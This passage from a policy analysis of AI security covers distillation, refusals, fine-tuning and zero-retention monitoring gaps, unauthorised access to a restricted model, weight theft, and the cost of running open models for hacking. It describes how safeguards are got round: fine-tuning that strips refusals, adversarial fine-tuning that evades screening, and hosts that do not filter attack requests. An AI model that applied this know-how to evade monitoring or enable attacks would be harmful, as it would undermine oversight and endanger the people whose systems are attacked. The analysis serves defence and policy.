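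In biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and on searching the web. Its scores rose substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer. But it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the internal biology tests, by one point, and was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

Training the model on 264 exercises from hacking competitions barely improved its hacking ability. Its score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error. In simulated networks, every version of the model scored zero unless given hints, as did o3.

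Wallace and colleagues also trained gpt-oss on successful hacking solutions from a forerunner of o3. This did not make gpt-oss better at hacking either, even though the forerunner had refused nothing. Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. It wasted time on slow commands, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. Filters on hacking requests don't withhold the ability to manage a long task, because developers want their models to have it.

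OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" risk level in either field, even after this training. That was good evidence for releasing this model, but it would be a mistake to apply it to current ones, since K3.1 Pro solves 81% of Moonshot's exploit tasks without any tampering. Wallace and colleagues may also have underestimated what an attacker could do. Their training set was small and had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and more pre-training might have added knowledge that reinforcement learning could not.

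They also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing open models. Several releases could each add very little but together reach a dangerous level. Moonshot's standard has the same weakness, because it allows open models to become more dangerous whenever closed ones do.

### Which capabilities can be withheld

Developers have a reasonable chance of withholding rare facts. A model cannot work out an arbitrary experimental result by reasoning, so it can't supply one that is missing from its training data and that the user doesn't have. A teacher model's refusals also help, because the student model has no other source for the fact. The protection ends when someone finds a text containing the result and puts it in a prompt or trains the model on it.

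Skills built from general reasoning and coding are much harder to withhold. A developer could probably make K3.1 Pro worse at exploits by removing more programming data, but the model it sells would then also be worse at programming. For hacking, the safer assumption is that refusals and data removal add little to the open-weight lag, though refusals may still stop people who would give up after the first one.

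Making a biological weapon requires both knowing particular facts and being able to work out why a laboratory procedure failed. Removing those facts from the training data could therefore block a project even if the model were excellent at troubleshooting. This makes thorough filtering more worthwhile in biology than in hacking, particularly for information that is not easy to find online.

### Measuring how much refusals slow a copier

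None of these experiments measures how many months refusals delay a copier. To measure this, the developer of a closed model could train three student models from the same open-weight base. One would learn from the closed model's answers with safeguards on, another from its answers with safeguards off, and the third would have no teacher. The developer would then give all three the same reinforcement learning and record how much compute each needed to reach a fixed score. The difference between the first two students would be the extra compute a copier needs because of refusals. Comparing the first student with the third would show how much the harmless answers still help.

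A determined copier would try to get around refusals, so the team training each student should be free to choose its own questions and switch to other teachers, within a fixed budget. A harmless subject such as medicine could stand in for the dangerous one, with the teacher set to refuse medical questions. The developer should repeat the test with one task that depends on rare facts and another that depends on general skill, because the delay could be very different between the two.

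The result would convert into time, as the saving from distillation did. If refusals doubled the compute a copier needed, they would delay the copier by about 3.5 to 7.5 months.

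## Fine-tuning, private hosting and partner access

Filters, monitoring and bans work only if the developer can see what people ask a model to do and can act on it. Developers offer "closed" models under several arrangements, which differ greatly in how much the developer can see and do. Someone who can't get past the safeguards on the ordinary product may be able to use the same model through a customer whose access has fewer safeguards.

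### What the developer can see and stop

| Arrangement | What the developer sees | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Whole conversations and the account behind them | One answer, or the account |
| Programming interface, on which other companies build products | Requests, but often not which person sent them | One answer, the customer, or one of its users if the customer labels them |
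| Fine-tuning service, where the customer trains the model further on its own data | The training data, the altered model and later requests | The training job or the altered model |
| Zero-retention contract | Each request during processing, then at most a brief alert | One answer, or the customer if alerts justify it |
| Another company's cloud | Whatever the agreement with the cloud company allows | Much the same as on its own interface, but with the cloud company's help |
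| The customer's or a government's own machines | Only what the customer lets out | Updates and support, but not a copy that already exists |
| Trusted-access programme, where vetted users get a stronger model or looser filters | The same as in whichever arrangement carries it, plus who the partner is | That partner's access |

With a programming interface, the developer's direct customer is a company, which may pass on requests from thousands of people. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, OpenAI sorts requests by risk, warns an organisation that repeatedly sends dangerous ones, and cuts it off if they continue, usually after seven days. Customers can attach a label to each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person instead of the whole organisation. But the labels are optional, and a blocked person can return under a new account unless the customer prevents it.

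A model installed on a customer's own machines is "closed" only in a loose sense, because the weights have left the developer's premises. Organisations that do secret work may insist on this arrangement, sometimes on computers with no internet connection. Encryption and special chips can make the weights harder to copy, but the developer can no longer see the requests and relies mostly on refusal training and the contract to prevent misuse.

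### Fine-tuning services

A customer of a fine-tuning service uploads sample requests with the answers it wants. The provider trains the model on these examples and keeps the altered version on its own computers. Most customers want something harmless, such as answers in a fixed format.

Models learn to refuse requests through training, so further training can weaken that behavior. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning makes models less safe and the results of safety tests less consistent. It also cites researchers who used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards of GPT-4, a closed model. A policy brief from Stanford HAI (2024), a university research institute, argued that closed models that customers can fine-tune are much closer in risk to open ones.

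That is a fair point about refusals, but the provider of a closed model can still filter requests, inspect the altered model and delete it. Microsoft screens the training data, stops the job if it finds harmful content above a set severity, and tests the finished model before the customer can use it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes testing models in 13 categories of harm and blocking any model that fails too often in one of them. None of the categories is specifically about hacking or biological weapons, and the closest covers instructions for illegal acts. Passing the tests is therefore weak evidence about the capabilities that access restrictions are meant to contain.

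Screening the training data also misses some attacks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) examines eight strong attacks that basic content screening could not detect. It tests an AI agent that scores the risk by inspecting the training data and the model before and after training. More than 1,400 audits, including some of five harmless models, showed that such an agent can detect harmful fine-tuning before anyone uses the resulting model. Stricter screening burdens honest customers, though. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users complain that the company rejects harmless files as unsafe without explaining why.

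A provider can also limit who may fine-tune. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-service fine-tuning platform to organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI gives no safety reason for the closure, but it still narrows the gap that fine-tuning leaves in access restrictions.

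The gap was already small for the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI offers this kind of training only for the GPT-4.1 family, released in April 2025, and recent open-weight models are far stronger. An attacker therefore gains little by removing an old model's refusals while its provider watches. Fine-tuning would matter much more if a company offered it to the general public for a model like Mythos Preview.

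### Contracts that limit what the developer keeps

Banks, hospitals and law firms often cannot let a supplier store their data. By default, OpenAI keeps API requests and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved customers can have their content left out of these logs. Automatic filters still check each request as it arrives. Without these logs, however, the developer cannot connect requests to one another, and the most sophisticated misuse may consist of many small tasks spread over several sessions and accounts.

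Anthropic therefore began requiring 30 days of data retention with Fable 5. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's attempt to do without retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which the data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, and automated checks search it for patterns across requests. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert, which they can use to decide whether to act against the customer. The customer may then choose to share the content to appeal.

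Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme in which the customer can keep its Claude logs in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of hacking, work on biological weapons and stolen logins. The controls are meant to be the same for customers who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the content. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer then has to find staff to handle the alerts.

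This scheme should work well against an outsider with a stolen login, because the bank that owns the login wants to stop the thief as much as Anthropic does. It offers less protection if nobody at the customer reads the alerts, or if the customer itself is malicious. Until the scheme is ready, eligible customers get plain zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which means each request is checked separately and then discarded, even though Anthropic considers this insufficient.

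OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models. If necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may store content its filters flag and have people read it. It must notify the customer in writing first, which also warns a customer who is misusing the models.

### Access that reached the wrong people

The best-documented case is Mythos Preview. A private chat group that collects information about unreleased AI models gained access to it on launch day. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the group used the login of a member who worked for a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group then guessed the model's web address from the way Anthropic had named the addresses of other models. An earlier data leak at Mercor, a start-up that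 supplies AI training, had revealed details of Anthropic's practices.

The access became public because members of the group showed it to Bloomberg, with screenshots and a live demonstration. Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, two weeks after the launch. Anthropic said that it was investigating the report and had no evidence that the access had gone beyond the contractor's systems. Two days later, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the group could still use the model. When the trade publication VKTR covered the breach in late April, Anthropic had still not confirmed that it had cut the group off. There seems to be no public account of how the access ended.

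Anthropic gave no indication in its statement that its own monitoring had noticed the group first. This is unsurprising because, according to The Decoder, the group used the model for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. Hacking requests might not have stood out either, because Anthropic had given its partners the model to look for software flaws. In a programme like this, the content of requests is a poor sign of misuse, so the developer has to check who is making them.

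David Lindner, a security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, concluded that if a random chat group had access, China must already have had it too. That is speculation, but the case shows that an intruder could use the model for two weeks without any public sign of it. A spy's access might have stayed secret for longer, because a spy would not have given a journalist a demonstration as the group did.

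The other known cases involve Claude models on general sale. Anthropic found the reseller network's fraudulent accounts itself, but it is not clear that its bans ended the network's access. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed on requests from their own customers. Anthropic traced these requests to July 2026 but has not shown that they stopped. It has also seen people misuse business customers' stolen logins, which it says is hard to detect without monitoring traffic. It does not say how many such cases there were or how they ended.

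A developer can act quickly once it knows whom to cut off, but picking out individual people is harder. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that during the American export restrictions in June, the security firm Dragos and the network company Cisco kept their access to Mythos Preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut out everyone, which suggests it had no quick way to tell which of its customers' employees were foreign.

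### How many partners to admit

Restricting access to allow time for repairs is of little use if hardly anyone can make them. Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, and it can send such fixes to every user in an update. Each additional partner can repair software that earlier partners don't maintain, but it also adds employees, contractors and logins that the developer does not control. Lindner thought that thousands of people probably had access through the first 40 or so companies, and that this made a leak almost inevitable.

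Suppose that 50 partners have access, about as many as when Project Glasswing began, and that each has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one partner does so within a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200 partners, roughly the number after Anthropic's expansion in June, the chance rises to 87%, and the average time until the first outsider gets in falls from two years to six months.

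| Length of the restriction | At least one leak, 50 partners | At least one leak, 200 partners |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 22% | 63% |
| 1 year | 39% | 87% |
| 2 years | 63% | 98% |

The 1% figure is invented and may be too low. It implies about a 1 in 700 chance that any of the 50 partners leaks on a given day, yet outsiders reached Mythos Preview on the first day. One case can't establish a rate, and the risk is probably highest at launch because a launch attracts people who hunt for unreleased models. The outsiders also got in through one of Anthropic's contractors, and a count of partners would leave out contractors.

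Partners also differ in how much risk they add. If 5,000 people have access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a leak, the yearly chance of at least one leak is again 39%. If risk depends on the number of people with access, a partner that admits ten named engineers adds far less than one that admits a thousand employees, and the developer can reduce the danger without turning any organisation away. Partners' risks are also linked, since many use the same contractors and login systems. For a given risk at each partner, these shared weaknesses make leaks cluster, so a year with at least one leak is less likely than the table shows, but such a year may bring several.

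These figures are less alarming because a leak of access ends when the developer closes the account. If that takes two weeks on average, leaks would lead to about one week of unauthorised use a year with 50 partners and about four weeks with 200. Intruders keep what they have already obtained from the model, such as a working exploit or transcripts for training another model, but they can't get anything new from it, and other outsiders remain shut out.

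Now suppose that each of the 50 partners holds the weights on its own machines, with the same 1% risk of losing them. The chance of a leak in the first year is still 39%, but the developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and the thief can pass it to any number of others. A developer can therefore reasonably let hundreds of organisations use a dangerous model on computers the developer controls, while giving the weights to almost none of them.

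The right number of partners also changes over time. The first partners can be the companies whose software nearly everyone uses. Later ones usually protect fewer people each, and smaller organisations may have weaker security, which is a reason to stop adding partners at some point. But as the release of an open-weight model with the same capability approaches, a leak does less harm, and organisations that have not yet repaired their systems need help more urgently. A developer that expects its restriction to last about six months should therefore start with few partners and add many more well before the end.

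## Stolen and leaked model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do on the day of the theft, without the time and expense of training or the loss of capability that comes with distillation. The developer can't undo the theft. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is running, points out that a competitor could reuse, fine-tune or sell access to a stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

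A thief can gain capabilities that no customer has by stealing the weights of an unreleased model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was making heavy internal use of a model it did not plan to release.

Stolen weights also come without the filters and monitoring that surround a closed model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Customers use Astra under safeguards, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could strip a model's safeguards and redistribute the model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that thieves lack developers' legal, commercial and reputational reasons to be careful.

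### RAND's five security levels

Most discussion of how well developers protect their weights uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. The report draws on interviews with about 30 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry. It sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, lists 38 kinds of attack that could help someone steal weights, and estimates how feasible each attack is for each class. It also defines a security level (SL) to match each class.

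| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical defences |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Industry best practice everywhere, with weights only on central servers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Few people with access, and two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits built into hardware, and four independent layers |
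| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, and eight independent layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Stopping a state requires kinds of protection that stopping criminals does not, because eight of the 38 kinds of attack are probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the work needed to reach it could take years, and completing all of it would probably require help from national security agencies.

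The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. Outsiders can't easily settle these disputes, because states keep their best operations secret.

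### How well developers say they protect their weights

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers without state backing. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* describes a programme meant to stop most such attackers, including criminal groups and corporate spies. That aim excludes state programmes that target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, and any insider who has or can request access to systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, so Anthropic was aiming for somewhat less than SL3. Anthropic's own policy recommends more for the industry, naming SL4 and calling for protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

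In early April 2026, around the time it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences and that well-resourced attackers would want the model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. The company also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default.

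These changes did not bring states into scope. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, relays Anthropic's statement that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop sophisticated insiders or states that exploit previously unknown flaws. The post credits Anthropic for admitting this, but notes that the public version of Anthropic's report blacks out the caveats on six of the ten controls it lists.

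OpenAI strengthened the protection of its weights after early signs that Astra might be dangerous and after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Outsiders can't tell from that alone which class of attacker the stronger protection would stop.

Some developers have made no public security commitments, and others have made vague ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 0% for measurable thresholds on containing its models. That developer had promised to make theft extremely difficult for non-state attackers, and eventually for states, but only after seeing evidence that its models were proficient at dangerous tasks. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that AI companies do not publish their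 security levels and that some researchers still had weights on their own laptops.

It therefore seems safest to assume that a determined state could steal the weights of any current frontier model. Plans to change this are at an early stage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn RAND's top security level into requirements for data centres. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author of RAND's report, proposes a national programme to reach that level.

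AI is also changing what each of RAND's classes of attacker can do. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that AI had collapsed the gap in labour and tools between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. If so, some criminal groups can now do what RAND expected only of states, and defences designed to stop criminals in 2024 will stop fewer of them. AI helps defenders too. Anthropic, for instance, uses its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it runs them.

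### The public record

RAND counted one known case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The first was LLaMA, which Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within about two weeks, someone had posted the weights online. The second was a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks show that handing out copies is risky but reveal little about how well a developer can guard weights that never leave its premises.

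The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed theft of frontier weights seems to have become public since. A warning from US security agencies in September 2026 concerned distillation, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Contractors gained access to Mythos Preview in April, but nobody took weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

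The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen model weights. A thief who copies a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Anthropic learned of the contractors' access from an outside tip. Most state-backed intrusions last for years before anyone discovers them, and many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that victims and governments had never disclosed the vast majority of the major state attacks the experts knew about. A company that does discover a theft may also have commercial or legal reasons to keep quiet.

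We can be fairly confident that theft has not yet made a current frontier model available to everyone, but much less confident that every developer still has sole possession of its model, because a state's theft is less likely to become public than an open leak. As an illustration with invented figures, if you start with a 30% chance that a state has stolen frontier weights, and think that one such theft in five would be public by now, hearing of none should lower your estimate only to about 26%. If you start with the same 30% chance that someone has posted frontier weights openly, which would become known perhaps 95% of the time, hearing of no such leak should lower your estimate to about 2%.

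### Limits on outgoing data

The size of the weights gives a developer one useful defence, because large files take a long time to transfer. At four bits per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, as many as Kimi K3, takes up 1.4 terabytes. Transferring it over a connection that carries 100 megabits a second would take about 31 hours. A model with 32 billion parameters takes up only 16 gigabytes at the same precision.

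| Limit on outgoing data | 1.4 terabytes | 16 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 19 minutes | 13 seconds |
| 100 megabits a second | 31 hours | 21 minutes |
| 10 megabits a second | 13 days | 3.6 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | 130 days | 36 hours |

Limiting transfer speed gives the developer more time to notice and stop a theft, but without monitoring it only delays the theft. If the security team has a 10% chance of spotting the transfer on any given day, it will catch a 31-hour theft about 13% of the time and a 13-day theft about 75% of the time.

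In May 2025, Anthropic called its own limits preliminary. It hoped eventually to set them so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would find it very hard to remove the weights before being detected. RAND's SL4 requires that hardware enforce the limit, so that an attacker who controls the software can't lift it.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits on outbound bandwidth. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly free of side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views are understandable. A model's answers need little bandwidth, since at roughly four bytes a token, 10 megabits a second can carry about 300,000 tokens. But a developer also has to send weights to new data centres, and its researchers move large collections of data. These transfers need exceptions to the limit, and each exception makes an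 illegitimate transfer harder to recognise.

The defence also weakens as smaller models become more capable. If a 32-billion-parameter model can one day do what Mythos Preview does, a limit that would have delayed the thief for 13 days will delay them for less than four hours.

Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the ideas behind the model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* notes that people can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation. A rival who learns them can develop similar capabilities sooner, but still has to train a model.

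### Whether a thief would publish the weights

According to RAND, a thief who wants to use stolen weights needs enough compute for inference and knowledge of the model's design, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. The largest models need racks of costly chips, which states and big companies have but most individuals don't. A criminal group could rent them, at some risk. A report by NTIA, a US government agency, notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, which affects how well legal takedown demands work. Such a demand may shut down one service without removing the thief's copy of the weights.

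A thief who can't run a stolen model can still post its weights online for others who can. The thief's goals therefore determine whether only one rival gains access or anyone able to run the model does.

A state that steals weights to gain an advantage has good reasons to keep them secret. Publishing them would give the same capability to its enemies and to criminals who might attack its own citizens. It would also reveal the theft, leading the developer to look for the security hole and close it. A state theft would therefore most likely give one more government the capability without making it available to the public.

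However, states can lose control of what they hold. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had kept secret for its own use. Within about a month of the most damaging release, the WannaCry attack used one of the tools to spread and infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. A stolen model could leak in the same way from any agency that held a copy.

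Other thieves have less reason to keep the weights secret. An insider who believes AI should be open to all would publish them at once. Criminals might demand a ransom and publish the weights if the developer refused to pay, or sell copies to several buyers, any of whom could pass them on. A state far behind in AI would have little lead to protect, so it might publish the weights simply to damage a rival's leading company.

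A rival company with the stolen weights could also spread the capability without publishing them. It could train another model to imitate the stolen one, using the full output probabilities that outsiders normally never see, and then release the result as its own open-weight model. The public would get much of the capability some months later, and the company would appear to have caught up unusually fast.

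*AI Security Priorities* estimates that theft could erase years of a country's technological advantage. That seems too high for the United States and China at present, because the best Chinese open-weight models are only months behind. This short lag also means that publishing stolen weights does the most harm early on. If an open-weight model would match a restricted one after six months anyway, publishing the restricted model's weights in the first week shortens the restriction by nearly six months, while publishing them in the fifth month shortens it by only a few weeks.

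According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as stricter customer checks, data retention and defences against distillation make it harder to obtain a model's capabilities in other ways. A developer that lengthens the open-weight lag therefore also makes its weights more valuable to a thief, and has to spend more on guarding them.

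## The cost of running a model once its weights are public

Someone who has stolen or freely downloaded a model's weights still has to run the model. That takes hardware with enough memory to hold the weights, and time or money for every token the model reads or writes. To attack a computer, the model also has to work as an agent, which takes someone with the skill to connect it to software that carries out its commands and returns the results. Until all three requirements are easy to meet, a capability can be public but still hard to use privately.

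### Hardware that can hold the model

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory, which must also hold the text the model is working on. Kimi K3's weights would take up 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each, but Moonshot stored some of them at higher precision, and a user's guide on Hugging Face puts the published files at 1.56 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used accelerator (a chip for training and running AI models), has 141 gigabytes of memory. Holding the weights therefore takes twelve H200s, or in practice two machines with eight each.

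Newer accelerators have about twice as much memory. AMD has published instructions for running Kimi K3 on a single machine with eight of its chips, and eight of Nvidia's B300s are also enough. According to the cloud company Northflank, Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, but that advice is for companies serving many users at once, and an attacker has only one user to serve.

Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, but renting them is much cheaper for a short job. If a B300 costs $40,000 to buy and $5 an hour to rent, eight of them would cost $320,000 to buy but $1,920 to rent for a two-day attack. Buying would pay off only after 8,000 hours, or eleven months of constant use. Thunder Compute advertises older chips from $1.09 an hour. A rental company has its customer's payment details, but nothing filters the requests to the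 model unless the customer installs a filter.

Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts, meaning that most of the network is divided into parts and only a few are used at a time. For each token, the model uses 16 of its 896 experts and about 104 billion parameters in total, which cuts the arithmetic by 96%. All the experts still have to be kept in memory, because the next token may need different ones. *Hosting 3T-Class MoEs (Kimi K3) on Recycled Hardware*, by another Hugging Face user, proposes keeping most of them in the cheaper, slower memory of second-hand servers to avoid buying accelerators for $100,000 or more.

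Smaller models need far less equipment.

| Model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits each | Hardware that can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 terabytes (1.56 as published) | One machine with eight of the newest accelerators |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 377 gigabytes | One machine with eight H200s, with room to spare |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 160 gigabytes | A desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of shared memory, from about $9,500 |
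| A typical model for home use | up to 40 billion | up to 20 gigabytes | One gaming graphics card, under $2,500 |

In June, Saxe pointed out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that an attacker could run GLM-5.2 on eight H200s "in a warehouse somewhere". GLM-5.3 is about the same size, but its smaller and cheaper variant, GLM-5.3-Flash, needs less hardware. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, puts the cost of that hardware at $5,000 to $15,000 and cites a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash generated about 20 tokens a second on a graphics processor that cost around $6,000.

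In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on a single gaming graphics card with the best models of any kind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that models running on home hardware match the frontier within a year or less. In the original text, preserved by Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 12 months and warned that the real lag may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks. The comparison used general tests of knowledge, reasoning and conversation, so the result may not hold for hacking.

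Epoch AI lists no later version of this comparison. GLM-5.3-Flash is the closest thing to an update, but it is eight times too large for the 2025 definition. Running it requires a computer that costs about four times as much as a gaming card, which an individual can still afford.

### Hosting companies

Most people who use an open-weight model don't need to own or rent an accelerator. They pay a hosting company for each token, as they would pay the developer of a closed model. In October 2026, *GLM 5.3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 42 companies that offered GLM-5.3, and *GLM 5.3 Flash API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 35 for the smaller variant, with prices from 3.2 cents per million input tokens.

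A host can filter requests and ban customers, which could in principle restore some of the control lost when the weights were published. But an attacker needs only one host out of 42 that doesn't look closely. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used GLM-5.3 to attack browsers and met no refusals or safeguards from any provider, including Z.ai itself. They had described the work as a security exercise, but a criminal could describe an attack the same way.

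The main risk for a criminal who uses a hosted model is that the host may keep logs. Saxe argues that logs were a serious deterrent with closed models, because investigators could later read an attacker's methods and targets in them. Running a model on private hardware removes that risk. Saxe also predicts a black market in hosted models, like the existing ones for malware and stolen logins, which would let criminals avoid the logs without needing their own hardware.

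### What a task costs in tokens

A full 100-million-token run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI also compared two pairs of models on short hacking tasks that both models in the pair solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In the other pair, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

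A price of $1.19 for 100 million tokens is possible because an agent rereads the record of its work at every step, so most of the tokens are text the model has already processed. Providers charge much less for such text if they processed it recently. The discount for GLM-5.3-Flash is 83%, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3-Flash*.

AISI used the developers' advertised prices but ran the open-weight models on other companies' hardware, so its actual bills may have been different. The V4-Pro figure is also out of date. *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reports that in August DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's peak-hour price from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens. If the whole bill rose in proportion, the $1.19 run would now cost about $5.40 at peak hours.

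These prices are per attempt, but an attacker cares about the price per success, which is the price of one attempt divided by the chance that it works. GLM-5.2's $46 attempt stalled partway through the network attack. Kimi K3 finished in one attempt out of ten, so if each attempt costs $50, a complete attack costs $500 on average. A human expert would need 20 hours to do the same work, so $500 is equivalent to $25 an hour, which is less than most experts charge.

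The costs of individual exploits vary even more. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, Heelan (2026) had agents write exploits for QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript, the language of interactive web pages. On the hardest task, the successful agent used 50 million tokens in just over three hours and cost about $50. Heelan ran four agents at once, which brought the total cost to about $150. The programs that run JavaScript in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as complex as QuickJS.

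Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, reports that GLM-5.3-Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome in Anthropic's tests for a much lower sum, $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. This figure is third-hand, and the price of one success is weak evidence of how often the model fails. Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 trying to attack Chrome with the full GLM-5.3, without success, though they succeeded against Firefox for about $1,000 per version. The two results for Chrome are compatible if the $20.40 exploit started from a known flaw in an old version, as the exploits in Anthropic's main benchmark do, because the cost of an exploit depends enormously on how much of the work somebody has already done.

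### Whether rich users get more from the same weights

Two groups with the same weights can get very different results if one has more compute to let the model reason for longer, check its work or make more attempts. In *Cut Off*, Leicht argues that access to the best AI will become scarce partly for this reason. Last year's abilities become cheap, but the newest ones have been getting more expensive to run, and attackers and defenders may need the newest ones to win against each other. Leicht expects that even when everyone can use a model, many will not be able to afford enough tokens to use it well.

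*The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what it costs to run benchmarks, provides good evidence for the claim about the frontier. It finds that much of the recent progress on advanced tests required more expensive models.

The simplest way to use more compute is to try again. The table shows the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, if attempts are independent and cost $50 each.

| Chance per attempt | $500 (10 attempts) | $5,000 (100 attempts) | $50,000 (1,000 attempts) |
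|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A budget of $50,000 is hardly better than one of $5,000 for a task the model can do one time in ten, but much better for a task it can do one time in a thousand. Money therefore matters most for tasks the model rarely completes. The table exaggerates its value for those tasks, because attempts are not really independent. A model that misses the crucial idea the first time may miss it every time, which could be what happened with Chrome.

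Falling prices shrink this advantage for any fixed task. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports a fall of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, or at least 3.3-fold a year. In the table, a tenfold fall would give someone with $500 the chances that $5,000 buys today. That would take a year if prices fell tenfold a year, 17 months at a fivefold rate and about two years at a 3.3-fold rate.

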